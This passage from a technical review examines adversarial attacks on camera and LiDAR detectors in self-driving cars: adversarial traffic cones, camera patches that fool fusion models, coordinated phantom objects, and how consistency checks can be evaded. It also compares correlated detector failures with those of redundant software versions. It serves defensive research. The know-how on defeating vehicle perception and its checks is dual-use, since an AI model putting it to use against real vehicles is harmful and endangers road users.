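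When Tu and colleagues trained MMF against continually updated rooftop objects and added a step that filters its image features, the share of hidden cars on XENITH fell from 43% to 3.6%. Average precision on unaltered data fell by less than one point. They warn that such training protects only against the kind of attack it uses. The defense was also less effective against false detections, which the object sometimes caused far behind the real car. This can happen because the model attaches image features to laser points that lie in roughly the same direction, so a strong pattern on the roof can affect a distant point. Two separate detectors wouldn't have this fault, because neither uses the other's features.

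### Newer detectors and a cone that stays in view

Many current detectors combine new sensor data with recent data, so they may retain evidence of an object whose latest image is misleading. *AdvMTO* extends object attacks to such detectors by simulating the same cone in the current recording and the earlier ones. It attacks two fusion models, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, and the camera-only model BEVFormer.

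The researchers inserted a digital traffic cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car in 150 nuScenes scenes, at three sideways positions in each. They kept only the 181 of 450 placements in which all three detectors recognised the unaltered cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. The success rates therefore exclude the other 60% of placements, where at least one detector fell short of that threshold.

Each detector had its own optimised cone, and an attack counted as a success when the detector's confidence within a metre of the cone fell below 0.3. Changing the colours alone succeeded 100% of the time on DeepInteraction, 85% on BEVFormer and 23% on BEVFusion. Changing the shape as well raised the rate on BEVFusion to 81%. Random colour patterns that altered the image by a similar amount didn't lower average confidence on any of the three.

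To find out which sensor mattered, the researchers gave the fusion models data from the attacked cone through one sensor and from the ordinary cone through the other:

| Data from the attacked cone | BEVFusion misses | DeepInteraction misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 44 of 180 (24%) | 181 of 181 (100%) |
| LiDAR only | 116 of 180 (64%) | 51 of 181 (28%) |
| Both | 148 of 180 (82%) | 181 of 181 (100%) |

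In tests on the same scenes, BEVFusion was more vulnerable through LiDAR and DeepInteraction through the camera, although both models use the same two sensors. The 2021 conclusion that the image is the weak point therefore doesn't hold for every fusion model.

These counts aren't misses by two separate detectors, as the LiDAR-only row shows. There, BEVFusion missed the cone in 64% of cases even though its images were unaltered. BEVFormer had found the ordinary cone in all of those images, so running it separately would have recovered every miss. A real object's altered shape would also appear in the images, so running BEVFormer separately would probably help less.

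### How far the simulated rates depend on the simulation

The *AdvMTO* success rate depended considerably on how the simulation handled the cone in earlier laser scans. BEVFusion uses the current scan and nine earlier ones. When the researchers recalculated the cone's laser points for each earlier position of the car, which is the most realistic method, the attacked cone succeeded in 82% of placements. The same cone succeeded in 78% when they left it out of the earlier scans, and in 59% when they copied the current points into them.

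The attack's effect also depended on distance. For a version trained at several angles, BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone was 0.07 at 6.5 metres, the distance used in training, and 0.60 at 10 metres. A car approaching this cone would probably detect it before reaching the distance where the attack works best. BEVFusion showed the opposite pattern with its own cone, as its confidence fell from 0.35 at 5 metres to 0.17 at 10. Two detectors can both have high miss rates and still partly cover for each other during an approach if they miss the object at different distances, which a joint table compiled at a single distance wouldn't show.

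*AdvMTO* also tests a rebuilt version of the 2021 attack on these newer detectors. This version uses one shape for all scenes instead of a new shape for each, and lets each point on the surface move up to 20 centimetres along each axis. It succeeded 73% of the time on DeepInteraction, 42% on BEVFormer and only 3% on BEVFusion. Part of the decline from the original 91–100% may come from using a single shape, and the older attack may also have been tuned less well because *AdvMTO* proposes a rival method. Still, the high joint miss rates of 2021 are specific to particular detectors and to shapes fitted to individual scenes.

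*AdvMTO* used only digital cones and leaves physical tests to future work. It tested each cone only on the detector it was built for, so it reports no rate of transfer to unseen detectors.

### What the published rates can bound

Of the studies described here, only the one by Yulong Cao and colleagues gives any of the four counts in a joint table under attack, and it gives only the number of objects that both detectors missed. The cascaded and fusion models have a single output, and *AdvMTO* includes a camera-only detector but no LiDAR-only detector to compare it with. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the challenges that research has overlooked.

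Separate miss rates for the same object would at least put bounds on the joint miss rate. These bounds are narrow for a strong attack. In the earlier invented example, miss rates of 90% and 50% put the joint rate between 40% and 50%. With miss rates of 43% and 34%, close to the figures for the two stages of F-PointNet, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 34%. Separate rates are therefore much less informative for moderate attacks, where a second detector could make the most difference.

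We cannot infer from an attack's success rate on a fusion model how often the attack would fool a separate detector. The attack on EPNet succeeded 63% of the time, but a separate LiDAR-only detector could have found all of the hidden cars or none of them.

A direct experiment would run a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on recordings of the same object. The researchers would publish how often both detectors, only the camera-only detector, only the LiDAR-only detector, or neither detected it. They would do this at several distances for an ordinary object, an unoptimised object of the same size and an attacked object. They would build three attacked objects, one against the camera-only detector, one against the LiDAR-only detector and one against both. If an object built against one detector often defeated the other, the detectors would share a weakness. If only the third object defeated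 both, joint failure would depend on the attacker having access to both detectors.

Much of the data for the first step must already have existed in 2021. Yulong Cao and colleagues had to check each detector's output separately to decide whether both had missed the object, so their 100 scenes for each object and detector pair would have filled the table.

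## Attacks on one sensor and coordinated attacks on two

An attacker can make a vehicle miss an object without finding one perturbation that defeats two detectors. If the vehicle uses a fusion model, altering what one sensor records may be enough. If it uses two separate detectors, the attacker can attack each in a different way.

### Attacking fusion models through the camera

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion models and a camera-only detector, BEVFormer, with printed patches that alter the camera images but not the LiDAR data. The attacker knows the model completely and has recorded the scene in advance. Some patches lie on the road to hide everything near them, and others go on the back of a vehicle to hide only that vehicle.

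| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Vehicle's confidence score, no patch | Vehicle's confidence score, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
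| BEVFormer (camera-only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, comes from a single model in a single nuScenes scene, in which the car waits at a traffic light. Cheng and colleagues built the patch on the first 245 frames and tested it on the other 245. The same kind of patch also reduced BEVFusion-MIT's performance but barely affected the other four fusion models.

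The patch on the vehicle worked against every model. The average score across the six fusion models fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, while the models detected other objects as well as before. This test also used a single scene.

The two models that the road patch defeated both process images with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. Most of the other models use a convolutional network, which mainly relates nearby parts. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the image regions most sensitive to attack shrank towards the objects. The road patch also had a short range. A larger version cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 metres, but by less than 1% at 10 metres.

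For a physical test, the researchers printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it. They put these photographs into 30 recorded frames and kept the original LiDAR data. The average confidence for the three people fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the printed pattern still works when photographed, but the researchers did not scan it with LiDAR.

### Why a separate LiDAR-only detector would keep working

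A fusion model computes one set of features from the images and another from the point cloud, and then combines them. Cheng and colleagues explain the weakness with a simplified network in which each combined feature is a weighted sum of image and LiDAR features. If an attack changes one image feature by Δ, a combined feature changes by

w × Δ

where w is the weight that the network gives to that image feature. Every later calculation uses the altered values, even though the LiDAR features are still correct.

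A flat camera patch should hardly change the output of a separate LiDAR-only detector, because that detector uses no image features and the patch adds almost no shape for the laser to measure. When a camera patch hides an object from a fusion model, the cause is the stage where the model combines the two sensors, so the result is not evidence that two separate detectors share a weakness.

These models would lose little accuracy on ordinary scenes without the camera. On the full nuScenes benchmark, BEVFusion-PKU scores 0.679 with both sensors and 0.649 with LiDAR alone, and DeepInteraction scores 0.699 and 0.692. The image input adds one to three points of accuracy, but it also gives an attacker a way to hide a vehicle that the LiDAR has recorded clearly.

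### How separate detectors become dependent again

A car with separate camera and LiDAR detectors still has to merge their outputs before it acts. Cheng and colleagues point out that a camera attack on such a system changes only the camera detector's output, and that the final result depends on how much weight the system gives each detector. They suggest that an earlier LiDAR-only attack on Baidu's Apollo succeeded because Apollo gives more weight to LiDAR.

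Take the earlier example of attacks that each work 90% of the time and succeed independently, and suppose that both detectors are otherwise always right. The merging rule then determines how often the car makes a mistake:

| Attack | Car brakes if either detector reports an object | Car brakes only if both report it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object from the camera detector | 0% | 90% |
| Hide an object from both detectors | 81% | 99% |
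| Show the camera detector a false object | 90% | 0% |
| Show both detectors a false object | 99% | 81% |

Requiring both detectors to agree protects the car from false objects in one sensor, but it lets an attacker hide a real object by defeating only one detector. Accepting a report from either detector has the opposite effect. Developers who want to avoid needless braking have a reason to require some agreement, but doing so gives up part of the protection a second detector offers against missed objects.

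Tests with ordinary sensor faults show that a system with separate detectors can still behave unsafely. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated faults such as a cracked lens or a misaligned LiDAR in Apollo, which processes camera and LiDAR data with separate models before merging the results. They ran each test with and without the fault to identify the safety violations it caused, and reproduced more than 60% of those violations in physical experiments. The study did not involve an attacker, but the same comparison would show whether an attack on one sensor changes the car's behavior.

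### Whether fusion resists attacks better than one sensor

The evidence in favour of fusion models comes mainly from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020). The paper presents four versions of one detector, which draws 2D boxes in the camera image. One took only images, another took only a depth map made from LiDAR points, and two used both. The early-fusion version combined the inputs at the first layer, the late-fusion version combined features just before the final stage, and both gave a single output.

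On 202 unaltered frames from the Waymo dataset, early fusion scored an mAP of 0.361, late fusion 0.350, the image-only detector 0.322 and the LiDAR-only detector 0.238. The researchers attacked one sensor at a time, changing either the whole input or only the parts inside the boxes around cars. In all four kinds of attack, the fusion models were more robust than the detector that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion was much more robust than late fusion when the attack covered the whole image.

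For a car with two detectors, however, the relevant comparison is with the detector that uses the other sensor. An image attack of any strength would leave the LiDAR-only version at 0.238. The fusion models score higher than that when not attacked and withstand weak attacks, but all of them performed very badly under the strongest whole-image attacks. Fusion is therefore better against weak attacks on one sensor, but a separate detector is better against strong ones. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The patch on the vehicle lowered the camera-only detector's score by 90% and the fusion models' scores by 79% on average, but all seven models' average scores fell below the detection threshold.

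Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD, which was then among the most accurate fusion models with public code. They had full access to the model and changed only the images, which hid 94% of the 10,920 vehicles it had detected and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists. They also built one visible patch for use on any vehicle, which hid 64% of them, while a patch of random noise hid none.

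AVOD nevertheless relied mostly on LiDAR. Park and colleagues tested this by pairing the image from one scene with the point cloud from another, in 360,000 combinations of 600 scenes. The model placed 91% of the boxes where the LiDAR data showed an object. The two results are compatible because a photograph of a different street is an ordinary image, while an attack searches for the rare images that outweigh the LiDAR evidence. Swapping or removing a sensor's data can show which sensor a model normally depends on, but not which one an attacker can exploit.

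### Adversarial training of fusion models

Training a fusion model on attacked data can make it less accurate and less robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, training an early-fusion model on attacks across the whole image lowered its mAP on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200. The adversarially trained model was also less robust than the original against all but the strongest image attacks, which defeated both models.

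Fusion models trained on image attacks also became much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks usually made them more vulnerable to image attacks, though by less. The one exception was a late-fusion model trained on LiDAR changes inside the boxes around cars, which stayed as robust to image attacks as before. Some of the added vulnerability probably reflects the models' lower accuracy on unaltered data.

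Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided much of the damage but brought only modest gains. All the models trained this way were less robust than the original early-fusion model when the attacker could move only the LiDAR points on cars. Limiting the training attacks to the cars usually worked better than allowing changes everywhere, even against attacks on the whole input.

Other studies had better results:

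| Study | Attack success before | Attack success after adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, hiding vehicles | 94% | 63% | Lower |
| Park and colleagues, creating false vehicles | 89% | 51% | Lower |
| Tu and colleagues, rooftop object | 50% | 15% | Lower by 0.5% |

Tu and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same restricted kind of attack, an object on a car's roof, which probably explains much of their success. They suggest that better ways of combining the sensors would make protection depend less on the type of attack. Park and colleagues also trained AVOD on images distorted by effects such as fog and snow, but the attack still hid 92% of vehicles.

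Separate detectors share no weights, so a developer can retrain one without changing the other. Yulong Cao and colleagues lowered their pair's joint miss rate this way.

### Two coordinated attacks

In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan studied coordinated attacks that aim to make both sensors detect the same false object. Their attacker is near the road with a clear view of the car and wants it to brake for something that isn't there. The attacker doesn't know the detection software's internal parameters but knows what kinds of sensors the car uses and can estimate their relative positions. The false camera image and the false LiDAR points have to appear in the same place and within the same fraction of a second.

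Khan and Hasan simulated only the outcome of such an attack, by inserting a car or a pedestrian into both the image and the point cloud of recorded KITTI scenes. The system reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. Its average confidence in these detections was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

The 85.5% mostly measures how well the system recognises realistic data in an unfamiliar place, because the inserted objects came from other recorded scenes and a good detector should report them. It is not the chance that a real attacker would succeed, since the simulation assumes that both signals arrive exactly as intended.

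The experiment also doesn't show that coordination was necessary. The paper describes the target as an early-fusion system that uses PointPillars for detection, but a survey by Khan and colleagues lists PointPillars among LiDAR-only algorithms. If the points alone were enough to produce a detection, the false image wasn't needed. Rerunning the 400 scenes with only the image changed, and then with only the points changed, would show whether the attack required both.

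The study didn't test hiding objects, which is what matters for joint misses. Researchers have separately hidden objects from cameras with patches and from LiDAR with false laser signals, but none of the studies described here measured how often both attacks would succeed at the same time on the same object. The two outcomes may not be independent. For example, an attacker's aim might be worse for both sensors when the car moves quickly, so the attacks would tend to fail together.

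*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes practical limits on LiDAR attacks. An attacker can falsify only a limited number of points, all within a narrow angle, and newer LiDAR units have protections against false signals. According to the survey, it is still difficult to create false objects within five metres of the car. These limits apply even to an attack on LiDAR alone, and a coordinated attack must also keep the camera and LiDAR data aligned.

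### Several LiDAR units covering the same area

Adding sensors of the same type can help when the attacker interferes with a sensor's signal. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with one, two or three LiDAR units whose fields of view overlapped almost completely. They applied two published hiding attacks to the central unit in 3,115 scenes. One displaces some of the points on an object, and the other removes a whole section of the scan.

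The software merged the points from all the units and passed them to one detector. The extra units therefore filled in what the attack had displaced or removed. These are the reductions in attack success compared with a single unit, with each attack at its strongest:

| | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, displaced points | 75% | 83% |
| Vehicles, removed section | 65% | 83% |
| Pedestrians, displaced points | 100% | 100% |
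| Pedestrians, removed section | 55% | 75% |

The pedestrian figures mean little, because with one unit the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack. The vehicle figures seem inconsistent. With displaced points, the share of vehicles found fell to about 30% with one unit but stayed above 99% with two or three. The attack therefore hid at most 1% of vehicles when there were extra units, so its success should have fallen by close to 100%, not 75% or 83%. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference, but both measures show that extra units help a great deal.

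They didn't test an attack on several units at once, and they expect an attacker to need a separate device for every unit that can see the object. Needing more devices makes the attack harder, but the units' failures still aren't independent if the attacker has enough of them.

Extra LiDAR units should help much less against an altered object, such as the 2021 traffic cone, because every unit would scan the same misleading shape and pass it to the same detector. Yulong Cao and colleagues hoped that different viewing angles would help, but the extra units in this simulation were at most about half a metre from the central one, so their viewing angles differed little.

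### What consistency checks catch and miss

A consistency check compares the outputs of two sensors or detectors and raises an alarm if they don't match. Khan and colleagues describe a common form that projects each LiDAR box into the camera image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it. Such a check can catch an attack on one sensor. If a road patch hid several pedestrians from the camera detector, the LiDAR detector would still report them and the mismatch would be obvious.

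Cheng and colleagues note that an alarm doesn't show which detector is right. When only the LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian, the camera may be under attack, or someone may be sending the LiDAR false signals. A car could brake in both cases, but then an attacker could stop it at will by making the detectors disagree.

Ordinary disagreement between the detectors makes this worse. In the nuScenes counts from Cao and colleagues, exactly one of the two detectors found the object in 31% of cases without an attack, and in 24% of cases within 10 metres of the car. A system that raised an alarm at every mismatch would do so constantly. If an attack made the camera detector miss everything within 10 metres, the share there would rise from 24% to 84%, which would be easy to notice across a whole scene, but an attack that hid a single vehicle would look like an ordinary miss.

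Some attacks produce no mismatch. Khan and colleagues cite "frustum attacks", which keep the false LiDAR data consistent with what the camera detects. A camera box gives an object's direction but not its distance, so a check that only compares boxes in the image can't detect when a LiDAR object is at the wrong distance along the same line of sight. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier defence that partly removes this weakness by using a pair of cameras to estimate distance. A coordinated phantom would also pass the check, since both sensors would record an object in the same place.

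A weaker check can fail even when only one sensor is under attack. Park and colleagues assumed that the system ignores any candidate box that contains no LiDAR points, and still created false vehicles 89% of the time by changing only the image. A box may contain points from the road or another object, and this check doesn't test whether they form the shape of a car.

If both detectors miss an object, the check finds no disagreement, and a vehicle's log shows none. The system could instead compare the current frame with an earlier one in which one of the detectors found the object.

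Checks over time also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a sensor error causes harm only if it survives fusion and the later stages of the driving software, and that tracking and prediction can filter out the error or amplify it. In one example, an attacker creates a false vehicle at a moderate distance, where LiDAR attacks are more practical. The tracking software follows it from frame to frame, the prediction software extends its path towards the car, and the car brakes hard. A check on each frame could miss this if fusion had already accepted the false vehicle.

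The main gaps Khan and colleagues identify in the 48 studies they reviewed include limited testing on real roads and a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors. Researchers evaluating such a defence would have to report its false alarms in ordinary driving as well as the attacks it catches, and test it against an attacker who knows how the check works.

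## Detectors and software versions compared

Separately written programs, image classifiers and the camera–LiDAR pair all fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Whether the figures show that separately trained detectors are as correlated as software versions depends on the measure, since some measures rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### The measured dependences side by side

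Separate detectors that read the same sensor on ordinary inputs provide a useful comparison. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven image detectors on pictures from a simulated car's front camera. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they published the share of objects on which both detectors erred and the share on which at least one did, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. Rough phi values calculated from these shares range from about 0.2 for FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, to about 0.7 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which are two versions of one design. The values are approximate because the published shares are averages over images and the calculation treats the two detectors as equally accurate.

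*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested a patch on detectors that each take a colour image and an infrared image as input, and *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested an attack that hides objects from camera-only detectors.

Most values of phi and several of the ratios in the table below were calculated from published rates. An empty cell means the study did not publish enough data to calculate the figure.

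| Systems compared | How the inputs were chosen | Failure rates | Phi | Coincidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 student programs, 1986 | At random | 0% to 1%, mean 0.07% | 0.04 on average | 10 |
| The most alike pair of these from different universities | At random | 0.03% and 0.09% | 0.59 | 1,070 |
| 48 agent-written programs, 2026 | At random | 0% to 1%, mean 0.04% | 1 for 121 of 210 pairs | 3.7 |
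| Letter classifiers, separate training data | Ordinary test images | 10% each | 0.57–0.58 | 6.0 |
| Photograph classifiers, separate training data | Ordinary test images | 34% each | 0.65–0.66 | 2.3 |
| Camera-only detectors FCOS and SSD | Simulated drive | About 20% on average | About 0.2 | About 1.8 |
| Camera-only detectors YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | Simulated drive | About 19% on average | About 0.7 | About 4 |
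| Camera-only and LiDAR-only detector | Ordinary driving scenes | 53.6% and 39.8% | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Colour–infrared detectors YOLOv8 and C2Former | Patch built to fool YOLOv8 | 89% and 91% | | |
| Camera-only detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 | Attack built to fool YOLOv3 | YOLOv5: 50% | | |

The average of 0.04 comes from the joint failure counts that Knight and Leveson published for pairs with one program from each university. Phi is defined for the 90 of these pairs in which each program failed at least once, and it is below 0.01 for 71 of them. For the 2026 programs, phi is undefined for the other 918 pairs.

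### Why the coincidence ratios do not compare

Two systems can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. Dividing this limit by the product of the two failure rates gives the largest possible coincidence ratio, which simplifies to one divided by the larger failure rate. For the camera–LiDAR pair this is 1 / 0.536, or about 1.9. For the most similar pair of student programs it is 1 / 0.000936, or about 1,070, and the pair reaches it because the Irvine program failed on every input the Virginia program failed on. The ratio can't reach 2 if either detector in a pair misses more than half its objects, however similar the two are.

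The ratio also changes with the failure rate when the correlation stays the same. If both systems fail at rate p, then

coincidence ratio = 1 + phi × (1 − p) / p

A phi of 0.40 therefore gives very different ratios:

| Failure rate of each system | Coincidence ratio at phi = 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 41 |
| 0.07% | 572 |

The number of systems also matters. The ratio of 10 for the 1986 programs counts each input once, whether two or eight programs failed on it. Counting every pair of programs that failed together gives 4,550 coincidences instead of 1,255, against about 128 expected, and raises the ratio to 36. If a ratio for one pair of detectors can be compared with either figure, 36 is the better choice.

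The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures varied widely among the 2026 programs. When the expected number is small, a modest change in it changes the ratio greatly. In each of the three languages, 419 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. Independence predicted 24 such inputs for Python and fewer than 3 for Pascal, so Ron and colleagues obtained ratios of 17.5 and 155. Shape of Code recalculated the expected numbers as 57 and 6, which would lower the ratios to about 7 and 71.

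### Phi and the conditional failure chance

Phi has less of this problem, but its maximum is below 1 when the two failure rates differ. The pair of student programs with a phi of 0.59 was at its maximum, since all the Virginia program's failures were shared. The camera–LiDAR pair had a phi of 0.40 out of a possible 0.76. Reporting the conditional failure chance next to phi helps because it gives the chance that the second system fails when the first has failed and the car or the voter depends on the second.

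| Failing system | Fails overall | Fails when the other has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Student program, other student program chosen at random | 0.07% | 1.8% |
| Agent-written program, other agent-written program chosen at random | 0.04% | About 15% |
| Letter classifier, separate training data | 10% | 62% |
| Photograph classifier, separate training data | 34% | 77% |
| LiDAR-only detector, after a camera miss | 40% | 58% |
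| Camera-only detector, after a LiDAR miss | 54% | 78% |

The figure for agent-written programs assumes that 18 of them share the same 419 failures, which fits the published totals. The agents' programs have a lower coincidence ratio than the students' in the first table, but after one program fails, a second is about eight times as likely to fail among the agents' programs as among the students'.

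In the data of Cao and colleagues, the LiDAR-only detector finds 42% of the objects that the camera-only detector misses, compared with the 60% it would find if their misses were unrelated. A second student program gives the right answer on about 98% of the inputs on which the first fails. Most of the gap between 42% and 98% arises because the programs are more reliable overall, not because their failures are less related.

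### What carries over from programs to detectors

The Eckhardt–Lee explanation, that some inputs are harder than others, applies to both detectors and software versions. Knight and Leveson reported that the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, contained several faults in common with other programs. Skill alone didn't prevent shared faults, and similarly, higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make neural networks' errors more independent.

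A detector learns its task from labelled examples, much as programmers learn from a specification what their program should do. An omission in the specification or the training data can reach every version, as when a list of ten object classes leaves out police vehicles. The coding agents shared a specification and some of their training text.

Knight and Leveson describe earlier software projects that tried to vary the specification. One had two specifications written independently in a formal language and compared them mathematically to find disagreements before anyone wrote the software. Another used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. Detector developers have a similar choice when labelling data. Two sets of labels drawn by different people under one rulebook resemble the second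 project's specifications. Labels drawn separately in the images and the point cloud, as in the Waymo dataset, are closer to the first project's, and comparing them could expose labelling errors before training.

The analogy between a dataset and a specification has limits. When a programmer's question revealed a flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent every programmer a correction. A network can't ask questions during training about unclear cases, such as a half-hidden bicycle. A specification is also meant to give a rule for every input, while a dataset covers only the examples it contains. But it is much easier to train two detectors on different data than to give two teams different specifications for the same program.

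Gottschalk and colleagues found that training small classifiers on separate data lowered phi. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how much a common specification contributes to common mistakes in programs, though people often raise the possibility. The analogy between shared training data and a shared specification is therefore plausible, but nobody can yet say whether their effects are similar in size.

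Similar designs also tend to share more failures, though the pattern is uneven. In Nagao and Machida's simulated drive, the three pairs within the YOLO family had a phi of about 0.7, while pairs that combined FCOS with another design mostly had values between 0.2 and 0.4. But the pair that erred together most often was SSD and YOLOv5n, whose designs differ. SSD was the weakest detector they scored, which may be part of the reason. For attacks, *SwitchPatch* reports success rates of 47% to 50% between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, compared with 26% to 31% for the same attacks on EfficientDet. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise found that attacks transferred well between models with similar architectures and image-processing networks, and poorly between different ones. The difference was smaller among agent-written programs, where 65% of same-agent pairs and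 55% of different-agent pairs with a defined phi had identical failures.

Redundancy can still help, but the gain from redundant detectors depends on how the system combines their outputs. In Nagao and Machida's tests, YOLOv8n erred on 19.4% of objects. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, both erred on 9.6%, and five different models all erred on 4.4%. When YOLOv8n ran on pictures from five cameras a few tens of centimetres apart, it erred on 9.7% of objects in all five pictures, so using different models reduced shared errors more than using different camera positions.

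These shares describe an ideal vote that always picks the right detector. Real voting rules lost some or all of the gain. With five cameras, the mean average precision of YOLOv8n fell from 0.522 to between 0.308 and 0.387, depending on the rule. When Nagao and Machida accepted every box that any of the five models reported, the mean average precision was 0.563, lower than the 0.588 of RetinaNet, the best single model. Requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410. Four models reached 0.609 when at least two had to agree. Voting among detectors involves a tradeoff between missed objects and false ones, whereas programs that each output yes or no have a clear majority.

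### What does not carry over

Knight and Leveson estimated how often programs fail together on random inputs. At most eight of their 27 programs failed on any of the million inputs, so a majority was right every time. The two most similar programs failed together on 323 of the million inputs, but an attacker who knew just one of those inputs could use it to make both fail every time.

The attack rows in the main table also don't give enough information to calculate phi. The patch built on YOLOv8 succeeded 89% of the time on YOLOv8 and 91% on C2Former. If both percentages refer to the same objects, both detectors failed on between 79% and 89% of them. Phi could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9, while the coincidence ratio would be between 0.99 and 1.10.

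Attack studies may also count failures differently from studies of programs, where the failure rate includes every failure. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only manipulated images that the target model had classified correctly before the attack, and describes this as standard practice. Transfer also depends on the model the attacker starts from. For LiDAR detectors, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) found that adversarial objects built using easily attacked detectors transferred better.

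The programs failed on less than 0.1% of inputs on average, whereas the camera detector missed about half of the labelled objects and the LiDAR detector about two-fifths. Phi may not stay the same as detectors improve. In Cao and colleagues' data, it fell from 0.51 beyond 50 metres to 0.16 within 10 metres, where both detectors miss far fewer objects. The overall value of 0.40 therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a pair that misses one object in 1,000. Developers also cannot easily measure phi at such low miss rates, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave for software.

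**Reference programs and matching thresholds.** The 1986 reference program was not exact either. In an earlier experiment with the same problem, rounding differences had made correct programs look wrong, so Knight and Leveson gave all the students one function for comparing numbers to limited precision. This tolerance affected only borderline cases, whereas the overlap required of a camera-only detector can decide whether a pedestrian whose box is half a metre off counts as found.

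The measured correlation between detectors' failures also depends on whether failures are counted by object or by image. In the program experiments, a run failed if any of its 241 results was wrong. The nearest equivalent for detectors is to count an image as failed if it contains any error, and Nagao and Machida published figures for both objects and images. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR both erred on 9.6% of objects, and both made at least one error in 29% of images. Their phi is about 0.41 over objects and 0.74 over images, where a single object that neither detector can find makes both fail.

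**Physically different sensors.** All the programs received the same numbers, as did the seven image detectors. A camera and a laser scanner measure different properties of the scene, which should make their errors less correlated, but the camera–LiDAR phi of 0.40 is no lower than the phi for several camera-only pairs. The two studies used different scenes, overlap rules and definitions of error, and false detections by only one detector probably lowered phi in the simulated drive, so this comparison does not show that a second sensor is useless. A fair test would score a camera–camera pair and a camera–LiDAR pair on the same objects.

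### Which form of the claim the figures allow

If "as correlated as software versions" means that failures are not independent in either case, the figures support it for ordinary inputs. In the first table, every group of programs and every pair of networks fails together more often than it would if failures were independent.

On nuScenes, the failures of StreamPETR and TransFusion-L were more correlated than those of a typical pair of the 1986 student programs, but less than those of the most correlated pair. Only four of the 90 student pairs had a higher phi, and most had a phi near zero. Among the agents' programs that failed at all, most pairs had failures that were either identical or nearly unrelated. One camera–LiDAR pair can't establish a typical value for camera and LiDAR detectors in general.

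There is no support for or against the claim on attacked inputs. The 2021 attack made both detectors of a pair miss the same object 91% to 100% of the time, far above any joint failure rate in the software experiments. But these rates aren't comparable, because the attack searched for bad inputs, while the software experiments measured how often they turned up at random. A comparable software experiment would let someone with full access to two programs search for inputs that defeat both.
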